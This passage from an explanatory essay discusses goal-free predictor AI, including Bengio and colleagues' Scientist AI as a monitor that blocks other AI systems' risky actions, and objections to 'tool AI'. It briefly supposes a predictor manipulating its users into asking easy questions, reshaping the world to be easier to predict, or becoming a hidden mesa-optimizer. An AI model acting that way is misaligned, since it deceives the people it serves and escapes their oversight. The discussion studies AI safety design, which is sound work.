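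This is an exception to the idea of a goal-free epistemic part, but it doesn't justify wishful thinking. The agent's goal doesn't change the number of red balls or what the agent saw. The goal affects the epistemic part through a fixed rule, which a designer could still protect from the planner. An agent with a single probability for each colour wouldn't need the extra record.

### A predictor without goals

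Some researchers would go further and build only the epistemic part. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI. One component would produce theories that might explain the available data. The other would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about which theory is right. The system would have no lasting goals and make no plans of its own.

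Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent needs goals and ways of acting on the world as well as intelligence. They suggest using Scientist AI to help human researchers and to check the actions of other AI systems. An engineer could block any action whose estimated chance of causing harm exceeds a fixed limit.

Suppose that the limit is 1%. A theory with a probability of 0.9 implies that an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, while a theory with a probability of 0.1 puts the chance at 20%. The average is

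0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209

or about 2.1%, so the system would block the action. A predictor that used only the most probable theory would have allowed it. People would choose the limit, and the predictor would gain nothing from an action being allowed or blocked.

The idea of an AI that only answers questions is older. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to Holden Karnofsky in 2011. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes but has no utility to maximize. The essay lists objections, including that such a system might manipulate its users into asking easy questions or change the world to make it easier to predict. Even a safe system could help people do harm.

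The first two objections apply to a predictor that tries to improve its long-run score. Training that stops gradients from following the effects of forecasts doesn't directly reward this, though it might still produce a mesa-optimizer that does it. Bengio and colleagues proposed a research plan in their 2025 paper but didn't test a finished system, so the paper doesn't show whether a very capable predictor would remain free of goals.

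A predictor that never acts also can't run its own experiments. It could study the records of a thousand patients, but it would need someone else to give the next patient the new drug. People could let it recommend experiments, but they would then have to decide how much an answer was worth and what risks to accept.

People can also turn the predictor's answers into actions. An engineer might ask what code would make a robot deliver the most parcels, then install whatever code the predictor outputs. The predictor can answer this question about the world without having the goal of delivering parcels, but the robot would then pursue the engineer's goal, including any mistake in how she stated it.
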